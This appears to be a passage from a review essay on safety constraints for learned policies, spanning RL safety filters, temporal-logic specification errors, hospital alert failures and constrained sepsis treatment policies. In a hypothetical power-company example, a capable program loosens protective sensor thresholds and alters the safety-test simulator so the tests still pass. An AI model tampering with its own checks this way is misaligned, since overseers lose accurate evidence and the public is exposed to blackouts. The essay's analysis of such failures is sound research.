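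Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly prove that if a robot keeps every attribute omitted from its objective constant, and the objective is suitable, every gain in the robot's score is a gain for the person. They add that this is hard to achieve when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. An expert who could list them all could also have put many of them in the objective.

The paper's other remedy is to update the objective regularly. At each update, the person includes the attributes where a small increase is worth the most for the resources it uses. In the example, these are initially revenue and engagement, and the person stops the robot when all four attributes reach 5. Updating this way guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than the person can react. If the robot also keeps the omitted attributes constant between updates,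 the process leads to the best possible state.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied the same difficulty in contracts, which cannot specify what should happen in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract. Both have to turn a goal into terms that can guide behaviour, and the terms don't fully capture the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that contracts have gaps because people make mistakes, terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through and drafting every clause takes effort. Designers of AI systems face similar obstacles, including the difficulty of measuring some things of value.

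The comparison suggests that adding clauses will not close every gap. Legal duties and common sense also supplement contracts, but not most constraints. If a builder renovates a kitchen on time and within budget but cuts through a gas pipe, the owner can complain even if the contract never mentions the pipe. A court can apply general duties of care, and the builder probably knew better anyway. A shield applies only its specification, so if the designers left out the gas pipe, the shield will let the policy cut it whenever doing so earns a reward.

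### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

A constraint also affects which actions a learner tries during training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of keeping a learner within safe limits. Masking lets the learner choose only from safe actions. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or a fixed backup. Projection moves an unsafe action to the closest safe one.

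Suppose a motor accepts commands from −10 to 10, but only those from −2 to 2 are safe at the moment. For a continuous range like this, Krasowski and colleagues mask by shrinking the whole scale to fit the safe range:

| Method | Policy outputs 8 | Policy outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Replacement | A random value from −2 to 2, or a backup action | 1 |
| Projection | 2 | 1 |

Projection turns every command above 2 into 2, so the learner gets more experience at the edge of the safe range than inside it. Random replacement spreads its experience across the range. Masking preserves the pattern of exploration but changes commands that were already safe. The study's version of masking needs a box-shaped set of safe actions with the same centre as the full set. If the real safe set has another shape, the method has to exclude some safe actions.

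Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. All three methods prevented every violation, while learners without them kept breaking the limits even after training had converged. On the drone task, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened much less than projection. Projection was harder to run because small rounding errors sometimes left its calculation without a solution.

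A small penalty for each intervention gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions. With the penalty, the filtered learners beat the average of the unfiltered ones. Crediting the reward to the executed action, as Könighofer and colleagues recommend, helped with projection but made replacement worse. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the replacement action is often one the policy would rarely have chosen, which interferes with algorithms designed to learn from the policy's own actions.

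Both tasks were small, and the researchers could calculate the safe states in advance. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) give another reason for caution about claims that filters improve learning. When they tried to reproduce earlier studies, they found that in some, only the filtered learners had easier starting positions or settings tuned for them. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once the researchers corrected such differences.

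### Taking the filter away

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies and tested each one with and without a filter. In their docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the two get closer. The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm and one type of filter, with all policies trained behind the filter:

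| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence on the filter was common in one task and absent in another. It also varied between policies that differed only in their random starting point. As in the Snake experiments, penalties made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Across the study, policies trained without a filter but penalised for violations were consistently among the best when they had to act without one. They had learned by breaking the rules, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

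If a filter is added only after training, the controller can repeatedly move towards a limit and be stopped each time, which makes its movement jerky. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small drone whose controller had been trained without its filter, and it followed the planned path poorly. A controller trained with the filter, and with a penalty that grew with the size of each correction, flew more smoothly and followed the path better. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept that a policy may come to depend on its filter, but do not consider this a problem if the filter stays on.

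Recent work mostly takes this view. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can reach the best performance that safety allows if it trains and operates behind the same filter, provided the filter prevents every violation and blocks nothing safe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also calls it critical to keep the same filter, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the policy's reward because a policy that pursues both reward and safety must reconcile conflicting aims.

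There is some evidence that reward alone cannot replace the filter. When *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed the filter but kept a reward for stability, the policy visited a much wider range of states and earned much less per step. The same study also shows that a filter can hide a weak policy. In a version of the pendulum task with a fixed time between decisions, the filter intervened in 80.6 per cent of steps, so it did most of the controlling.

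If the reward leaves out safety, then safety is an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense, and the filter sets its minimum level. If safety competes with reward, we should expect the policy to operate close to that limit, where a small error in the filter's model matters most. If the filter fails, nothing in the reward discourages unsafe actions, as in the mine with the static shield.

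### Constraining only the catastrophes

Defenders of constraints can reply that a constraint only has to exclude outcomes nobody could accept, such as an explosion, a fatal dose or a city-wide blackout. It does not have to describe everything people value. Unacceptable outcomes are far fewer than slightly disappointing ones, and experts largely agree on them. If the program then exploits something the constraint leaves out, people can notice and repair the loss.

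This reply is strongest when the constraint limits the harm rather than one way of causing it. The rule "Never leave the boiler off for more than 12 hours" still permits a similar schedule that is also harmful, whereas "Never let the pipes fall below 2 °C" covers every heating schedule, including those the owner has not imagined. In the example with three plans, banning plan A led to the worse plan B. Banning every plan with a harm above 5 would have removed B and left A, whose harm is 3, and no search could have found a permitted plan with a harm above 5.

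A smaller permitted set also helps when we can't predict what the learner will choose, because removing options can never increase the greatest harm that remains possible, even if it increases the harm of the option the learner chooses. If the set is small enough, experts can inspect every option in it. Arbital recommends listing what a system may do rather than what it may not do. The household robot's list of things that may get wet worked this way, though it also blocked some acceptable actions.

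Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, support part of this reply and challenge another part. They agree that designers can usually patch any particular failure once they have identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove a lower limit on the information a fixed objective must contain if a very capable system is to pursue it safely:

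information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome, and D measures the gap between an acceptable result and the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective. If the best possible result scores 1, an acceptable one scores 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective must then contain at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice, because describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes and the system might need millions of alternatives. Their conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are. The basic version of the theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but a short rule such as "no blackout" covers a vast number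 of outcomes.

They also prove that a system with limited capabilities can do better than the starting point, even if its objective contains very little information. Their limit keeps the system's behaviour close to a harmless baseline rather than banning particular actions, but the result supports the idea that less room to optimise can mean less harm. The proof shows that a suitable limit and objective exist, but not how to find them.

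Their example of a power company shows that a constraint on catastrophes must also protect the evidence it relies on. A capable program manages the company's software and earns its reward for causing few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a threshold, so the program loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A rule against blackouts would not help if it relied on the same thresholds and simulator, so the expert would also have to put the sensors, thresholds and tests beyond the program's reach.

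## How rules are written, checked and kept up to date

A constraint can fail even when the learner does nothing to get round it. An expert has to put the knowledge into words, an engineer has to turn the words into code, and somebody has to check that the code matches the words. The code may then run for years while drug companies release new products, hospitals replace their software and doctors change their minds about what is safe.

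### From a sentence to a formula

Engineers often write specifications in linear temporal logic, whose operators include G (always), X (next) and F (eventually). The language is small, but people misuse it surprisingly often. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) began studying these mistakes after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's introduction to temporal logic contained an error that nobody else in the room seemed to notice.

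In one study, students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some temporal logic did short translation exercises. When translating English into formulas, the students got 47 per cent of their answers wrong and the researchers 28 per cent. Both groups did better at translating formulas into English, with error rates of about 23 and 15 per cent. People who write constraints need to translate in the harder direction, from English into formulas.

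One exercise asked for a formula which says that a red light comes on at exactly one step, and that this step can be the first or any later one. A typical wrong answer was

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

where ¬ means "not". In words, the light is on at some step and off at every step after that. The mistake is that F may pick any step. If the light goes on, off, on again and then stays off, the formula is true because of the second flash, even though the light was on twice. A correct version is

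F red ∧ G(red → X G ¬red)

This requires the light to come on at some point, and to stay off permanently after any step when it is on. Fifteen students and two specialists in formal methods made the same mistake, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper. In a hospital, the mistake could turn "give exactly one loading dose" into a rule that permits any number of loading doses, as long as they eventually stop.

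The most common error was to leave out G. In the mine example, the ban on pumping in methane would then read

methane → X pump off

which applies only to the first step. A shield built from this formula would let the pump run in methane at any later time. The participants had no software to test the meaning of their formulas, so engineers at work may catch more of these errors.

The notation caused some of the trouble. In one version of the language, X was written as "after". Some students wrote "red after (not red)", as they would in English. The software accepted this but gave it a different meaning, because it treated a space between two terms as "and". The board of the modelling tool Alloy has since agreed to change how the tool treats spaces, so that such a formula produces an error.

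Specialists make mistakes in longer projects too. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) translated part of a safety standard for automated vehicles into temporal logic, so that a program could search driving records for events such as a dangerous cut-in. Their early formulas did not require the situation to be safe at the start. In temporal logic, "p until q" is true immediately if q already holds, so most of the formulas were trivially true for some recordings, such as those that began with two cars already dangerously close. The team added a clause that requires a safe period first. A human reader of the standard would probably assume this, which makes it easy to leave out.

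People sometimes know that a rule they wrote does not express what they meant. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants wrote rules for how objects should be arranged, and tended to disagree that the rules captured their intention. They also arranged objects, and a program inferred rules from these demonstrations. The inferred rules matched the 12 reference formulas at rates of 0.74 to 1, compared with 0 to 0.86 for the rules participants wrote.

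### Checking a rule by reading it

Researchers often recommend formal specifications because people can read them, unlike the weights of a neural network. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers that made this kind of claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on anyone except the paper's own authors.

In one study, 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants saw the starting positions and a formal rule for blue's movements. They could answer that the rule was valid, meaning every plan that obeyed it would win, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans in which blue lost.

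On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the rules were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

The participants usually approved both valid rules and rules that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many of them looked for a winning plan and stopped when they found one, although a valid rule has to exclude every losing plan. In a safety review, approving a faulty rule is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because the faulty rule goes into use.

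Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who knew formal methods were very confident in both cases. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.279, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in ranking. Some rules were presented as English text or a decision tree instead of a formula. Participants preferred the English, but neither format significantly changed their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot have been the only obstacle.

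The task was new to everyone, and a wrong answer cost a participant less than a dollar, so professional reviewers with more practice and more at stake might do better. But real specifications are often longer than the ones in the study, which had 17 to 49 symbols, and real opponents move. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's data and found signs of the same bias. People had more trouble recognising sequences that broke a formula than sequences that satisfied it.

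In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, in which learners work through problems instead of only reading about them. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, but participants who used active learning, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than those who did not.

### Hospital alerts that stopped working

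Hospitals have long experience of keeping large sets of expert rules running. Their record systems show alerts when, for example, a patient is due for a test. These alerts advise doctors and do not usually block anything, but they depend on the same upkeep as a guard. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston:

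| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule did not | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing alerts |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two conditions that no child could meet | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts |
| Reminders of all kinds | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 false alerts |
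| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | A separate drug-classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 false alerts |

The number of patients affected was smaller, because the same alert can appear many times for one patient.

Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats but can disturb the thyroid, so the hospital used an alert to prompt yearly thyroid tests for anyone who had taken it for at least a year. When the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, existing patients kept the old code and their alerts continued. New patients received the new code, which the alert rule did not include, but they would not have triggered an alert in their first year even under the old code. The number of alerts therefore fell only gradually, and nobody noticed until a researcher tried to demonstrate the alert during a study comparing record systems from different suppliers.

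The lead alert stopped because an engineer had added conditions on sex and smoking status without filling in any values, and the software always treated such conditions as false. The engineer may have meant to edit a different rule. The change log had no entry for the edit, so the investigators had to restore backup tapes to find out what had happened.

Users reported the false alerts almost immediately. One two-month-old boy's record showed reminders for mammograms and cholesterol tests. The missing alerts lasted for years because doctors had little reason to notice that a reminder had not appeared. A guard on a learned policy can fail unnoticed in the same way, since it may stop intervening either because it is broken or because the policy has stopped making mistakes.

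Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, describes such a case at a large Korean hospital. The hospital's software was supposed to block orders above the maximum dose for high-risk drugs, but nine got through before staff rechecked the program and corrected an error. Prictor argues that Australian courts would still mostly hold the doctor responsible for catching a bad recommendation. If a learned policy acts without a doctor's approval, there may be nobody with that responsibility.

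These problems are not peculiar to one hospital. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. The sample was small and not representative. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later collected 68 faults from 14 American sites. The most frequent causes were as follows:

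| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer built a sound design incorrectly | 14 | A screening alert starts at age 10 instead of 16 |
| The design itself was wrong | 11 | A rule meant for all heparins lists only one kind |
| A new code or term appeared | 10 | A rule does not recognise a new brand of a drug |
| The record software had a bug | 10 | Importing a rule scrambles its diagnosis codes |
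| Staff moved the rule between computer systems | 7 | An untested rule goes live along with tested ones |
| The permitted values changed | 6 | The system starts storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds |

Just over half of the faulty alerts had never worked properly. The rest broke later, often because of a change in another system. Users discovered 37 of the 68 faults, and 5 were found through testing. These counts understate the value of testing because the study left out most faults that staff caught before the alert went live. False alerts outnumbered missing ones by 33 to 18. The true share of missing alerts is probably higher, since users rarely report them.

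A new product can also make a correct rule wrong. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine rules that failed because they mishandled the way a patient takes a drug. Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking. One hospital's rule reminded doctors to offer treatment to smokers who were not already taking varenicline or a similar drug. In 2021, American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The hospital's list of these drugs automatically included the spray, so the reminder no longer appeared for smokers who used it. One of the researchers found the fault after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

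Somebody has to decide for each drug whether a rule should distinguish between the ways it is given. At several hospitals, eye drops containing timolol suppressed a reminder to give heart patients a beta-blocker. Always treating different forms of a drug separately can also fail. Another hospital's software ignored duplicate prescriptions if the patient took the drugs by different routes, so it gave no warning when a patient received one anticoagulant by mouth and another by injection.

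Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, searched for faulty alerts at the Mayo Clinic by looking at those that staff dismissed most often. Of about 1,500 alerts that interrupted people's work, 11 accounted for nearly half of all dismissals. Staff dismissed these 11 about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the others.

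One alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Dismissals rose sharply in April 2023, although the team found no error in the rule and no change to it. The clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about that time. The alert also interrupted bedside nurses, who considered this a job for infection-control staff. The team recommended showing the alert only to those staff, without interrupting them.

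This screening method is quick, but it cannot find an alert that has stopped appearing, because nobody can dismiss an alert they don't see. Counting how often each alert appears can reveal this problem. Wright and colleagues (2016) found the lead fault by plotting daily counts for all 201 of their hospital's active alerts. Al Wahsh and colleagues add that every alert needs an owner after its launch, since their clinic had no clear arrangement for who should keep improving theirs.

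### When the medical advice is wrong

In 2001, Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues published *Intensive Insulin Therapy in Critically Ill Patients*, a trial of 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Belgium. Doctors gave one group enough insulin to keep blood glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL. They gave the other group insulin only if glucose rose above 215, aiming for 180 to 200. In the tightly controlled group, 4.6 per cent died in intensive care, compared with 8.0 per cent in the other. Professional organisations then recommended tight control, and many hospitals adopted it.

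The NICE-SUGAR investigators (2009) tested tight control on 6,104 patients in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, and found the opposite:

| | Tight control | Conventional control |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose target | 81–108 mg/dL | 180 mg/dL or less |
| Died within 90 days | 27.5% | 24.9% |
| Severe low blood glucose (40 mg/dL or less) | 6.8% | 0.5% |

That is 26 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, though the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger given the trial's margin of error. Later in 2009, American diabetes specialists recommended a range of 140 to 180 mg/dL for most critically ill patients.

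A hard constraint written in 2005 could have required insulin whenever glucose was above 110. If training on patient records had produced a policy with a safer target of 150, the guard would have overridden it every time and forbidden the whole range that doctors now recommend. The hospital's reports would have looked excellent, with more patients within the target. Better coding could not have prevented this, since the code would have done what the experts wanted.

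The two trials may both be right. Most of the Belgian patients had undergone heart surgery and received a lot of glucose through a drip, and their comparison group had higher blood glucose than the one in NICE-SUGAR. Tight control may have helped those patients and harmed others. If so, the mistake was to apply the result too widely. An engineer could reduce this risk by writing the trial's conditions into the rule as assumptions, so that a monitor can flag patients who do not meet them.

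Trials often overturn established medical practices. Vinay Prasad and colleagues examined ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for *A Decade of Reversal* (2013). Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40 per cent) found it worse or no better than a simpler or older alternative. Another 138 supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) counted 396 reversals in more than 3,000 trials from three leading journals.

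Researchers are more likely to test a practice they doubt, so the 40 per cent figure cannot be applied to medicine as a whole. But a hospital that encodes hundreds of recommendations should expect some of them to be wrong. Doctors can dismiss a mistaken alert, but they cannot override a mistaken hard constraint unless the designer has provided a way to do so. It makes sense to reserve hard constraints for well-established dangers, such as a known lethal dose, and to use warnings for targets that rest on a single trial.

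### What a proof checks

Proving that code meets its specification used to be too expensive for most projects. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs cover security properties, and in some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

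Proofs that take little effort to produce could eliminate many of the errors engineers make when they turn a sound design into code, but they do not check the design. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program could satisfy this specification and still calculate the wrong answer. Similarly, an engineer could have proved that the thyroid alert appeared for every eligible patient with drug code 40. The proof would have remained valid after the drug's code changed to 7099, even though the alert failed for new patients.

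*AuXSpec* (2026) counted specification errors in a set of 300 programming problems with formal specifications. Human review and failed proof attempts together revealed 14 errors. Review alone caught 9 of them. In those 9 cases, the researchers had already proved that a runnable version of the specification agreed with the written version, but both were wrong in the same way. Proof attempts exposed 2 errors that the reviewers had missed, and both methods found the other 3. Neither method can therefore replace the other.

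Errors can also arise in connecting a specification to the rest of the system. In *SpecGuard* (2026), AI models wrote formal specifications for software tasks, and a program used them to judge whether the tasks' tests were fair. The researchers examined 99 incorrect verdicts and traced 20 per cent to specifications that were wrong or too narrow, and 69 per cent to the step that matched the specification with the tests. The hospital alerts had a similar weakness in the codes that linked each rule to the patient's record.

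*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, because no independent record of the user's intention exists. The user's judgment is not enough for a medical rule, which can match what doctors intended and still be medically wrong. Doctors in 2005, for example, would have confirmed that they intended a tight glucose target.

### Catching mistakes before and after launch

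Concrete examples are a good place to start, because people who cannot write a formula can often say whether an outcome is acceptable. If an engineer shows an expert a red light that flashes twice and the expert rejects it, the engineer can discard any formula that allows it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which a program shows the user sequences of events and discards every formula that disagrees with the user's answers. If each answer eliminated half of the candidates, 20 answers would reduce a million formulas to one. The method still depends on the user answering correctly and on the right formula being among the candidates.

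The same examples can serve as tests after launch. If a hospital had run its lead alert every night on an imaginary two-year-old who had never had a lead test, the check would have failed on the first night. To catch the amiodarone fault, the test would have had to enter a new prescription each time, because an imaginary patient created before November 2009 would have kept the old drug code and the alert would still have worked. Wright and colleagues (2016) recommend testing rules in the live system after every related change, including rules that nobody meant to alter. Some hospitals do not allow tests in the live system.

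*A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes how a program can also check whether a set of rules is consistent. Such a check would expose the conflict between the mine's two pump rules. A related check can find rules that are trivially true, like the early driving formulas. But a false rule can be consistent with all the others, and automatic repair of the mine's rules showed that a consistent set can still be dangerous.

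Two people can also write the same rule independently. A program can then compare their formulas and produce a sequence of events that one permits and the other forbids. Two writers who each have a 28 per cent chance of making an error, as the researchers in Greenman's study did, would both be wrong about 8 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. In practice many people make the same errors, so writers with different knowledge are more useful than two similar ones. A pharmacist might have thought of timolol eye drops when a programmer and a heart specialist did not.

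Expiry dates prompt reviews of rules that may be outdated. A tight-glucose rule written in 2005 with a two-year limit would have come up for review in 2007 and 2009. In 2008, Frank Brunkhorst and colleagues published *Intensive Insulin Therapy and Pentastarch Resuscitation in Severe Sepsis*, a German trial that had stopped tight control early because too many patients developed severe low blood glucose. With fixed dates alone, the rule would have gone unreviewed for about a year after this warning, so owners should also review a rule when important new evidence appears.

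Letting a rule switch itself off when it expires is risky. One site in the 2018 collection by Wright and colleagues had a flu-vaccination alert that staff had to switch on every year. In two separate years, the person responsible was on leave and the alert never appeared. For a rule that prevents serious harm, it would be safer to notify the owner and a deputy, and to keep the rule running until one of them has reviewed it.

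AI models can now draft rules too, as they did for MedDEx's treatment guidelines. This saves work, but somebody still has to check the draft, and Siu's participants were poor at that. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven students used an AI tool to write specifications for short programs and succeeded in 86 per cent of the tasks they did with it. However, each task came with tests that only a correct specification would pass. A hospital would first have to write such tests itself, and its experts would have to decide the right answers.

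## Rules on treatment policies for sepsis and diabetes

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. They disagree about the best doses but agree that some choices are dangerous, such as giving more fluid to a patient who is already overloaded. Expert constraints suit sepsis treatment because a specialist can rule out the worst doses without knowing the best one.

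Researchers who design insulin policies can test them on simulated patients. Sepsis researchers have no simulator of similar quality, so they mostly train and evaluate their policies on hospital records.

### What the AI Clinician learned

In 2018, a team at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning program that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. It learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from Boston. The designers sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and the possible treatments into 25 combinations of doses. The program received a positive reward if a patient was alive after 90 days and a negative one if not, and so learned which doses tended to precede survival in each group.

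A reward like this penalizes an extreme dose only if the records link it to death, and the records contain few examples because doctors rarely give extreme doses. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) warns that learned policies can recommend excessive doses or abrupt dose changes, which may cause irregular heartbeats and organ damage.

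Similar policies also treat more often than doctors do. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors gave neither fluids nor vasopressors about 25 per cent of the time, and every learned policy made that choice less often.

Yan Jia, a safety researcher at the University of York, later reviewed the AI Clinician with the Imperial team and found that it had no hard-coded rules to prevent obviously dangerous decisions. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) compares such decisions to a self-driving car reversing into a wall.

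### Four dangerous scenarios

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and medical literature to define four hazards. For each one, they counted how often doctors facing the situation had made the hazardous choice. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

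| Situation | Hazardous choice | Doctors who made it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B. Mean blood pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg of vasopressor per kg a minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C. Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D. Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

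The counts are of decisions, so one patient can appear many times.

Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice. They found the size of the penalty by trial and error. The results for all 984,269 decisions were as follows:

| Decision-maker | Hazardous choices | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 99.5 |
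| AI Clinician with penalties | 18,929 | 90 |

The retrained policy made 12 per cent fewer hazardous choices than the doctors, but only 6 per cent fewer than the original AI Clinician. The penalty was a soft constraint, and nearly 19,000 hazardous choices remained. The doctors' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Overlap between the scenarios could explain a difference, but one this round may be a mistake.

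The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressors more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure. However, even the smallest vasopressor dose avoids the penalty in scenario A, so the policy could also have learned to give doses too small to help. The count of hazardous choices does not show which of these happened.

Festor and colleagues mention that the four scenarios don't cover giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. The scenarios also leave out abrupt changes of dose.

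### Judging a policy from past records

The "estimated value" in the table is an attempt to predict how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody used on them. A common method gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have. For each patient, the program multiplies one ratio per decision:

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment, and b is the probability that the doctors would choose it. The program then takes a weighted average of the patients' outcomes. Nobody knows b exactly, so researchers must estimate it from the same kind of records.

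After many decisions, a few patients can dominate the average. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) measures this by the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With 500 patients of equal weight, the effective sample size is 500. If one patient carries half the total weight and the other 499 share the rest equally, the effective sample size is about 4.

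A terrible policy can also get an excellent score. Suppose the records contain 100 critically ill patients, all treated, of whom 40 died, and 100 mildly ill patients, all untreated, of whom 2 died. A policy of never treating anybody matches the records only for the mildly ill. The critically ill get a weight of zero, so the policy's estimated survival rate excludes their deaths and comes out at 98 per cent, compared with the doctors' actual rate of 79 per cent. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* describes this problem in sepsis, where doctors rarely withhold treatment from critical patients.

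Doubly robust methods combine the weights with a learned prediction of outcomes. On small samples, they can produce impossible estimates, such as an average score above 1 for a policy when survival earns 1 point and death earns −1.

The AI Clinician's estimated value of 99.5 is similarly suspect. The 2018 system gave 100 points for survival and −100 for death. If Festor and colleagues kept that scale, 99.5 would mean almost every patient survived. The fall to 90 after retraining is hard to interpret because the new reward subtracts points for hazardous choices. Festor and colleagues did not assess whether the choices they called safe led to better outcomes.

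### Guideline rules with learned weights

In *Delphi*, Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a sepsis policy that uses two kinds of if-then rules. Doctors supplied clinical guidelines for the first kind. A program extracted the second kind from a neural network trained on patient records, so those rules reflect what the network learned rather than expert knowledge.

One example rule recommends a medium dose of vasopressor if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The program scores each condition from 0 to 1, with a smooth curve in place of a sharp threshold. For a patient with a mean blood pressure of 55 and a lactate level of 3.8 mmol/L, Tao and colleagues score the conditions at 0.9 and 0.7. They multiply these by the rule's learned weight, here 0.8:

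support = 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504

Without rounding the two condition scores, the result would be 0.46. Because the scores are multiplied, a rule with many conditions gets little support even if the patient clearly meets them all. Five conditions at 0.9 each would give only 0.59 before the weight is applied.

Training can also change the weight. If it lowered the weight in the example to 0.1, the support would fall to 0.063. A lower weight could usefully weaken an outdated guideline, but it could also weaken a rule against a danger that rarely appears in the records. These guideline rules are soft constraints because the final decision combines their support with the neural network's estimates.

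Tao and colleagues tested Delphi on records of 4,189 patient stays. By one weighted estimate, Delphi scored 1.47 and the original AI Clinician 0.94. When they averaged the estimate over 100 resamples of the data, Delphi scored 0.78 and a version of the AI Clinician with 100 patient groups scored 0.87. Removing the rules cut Delphi's first score to 0.91 but raised its resampled score slightly, to 0.80, so the rules helped by the first estimate and made little difference by the second.

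In another test, Tao and colleagues gave a rival method, DeD, six patient groups similar to Delphi's. DeD's doubly robust score rose to 3.02, compared with 1.29 for Delphi. They explain that DeD's cautious choices stay closer to what doctors did, which raises this kind of score.

Eight intensive-care doctors also rated decisions for 50 patients on a seven-point scale, without being told whether each decision came from Delphi or the original doctors. Delphi's decisions averaged 5.01 for safety, compared with 4.54 for the original doctors' decisions. The panel would have adopted 83.75 per cent of Delphi's recommendations and 78 per cent of the original doctors' decisions.

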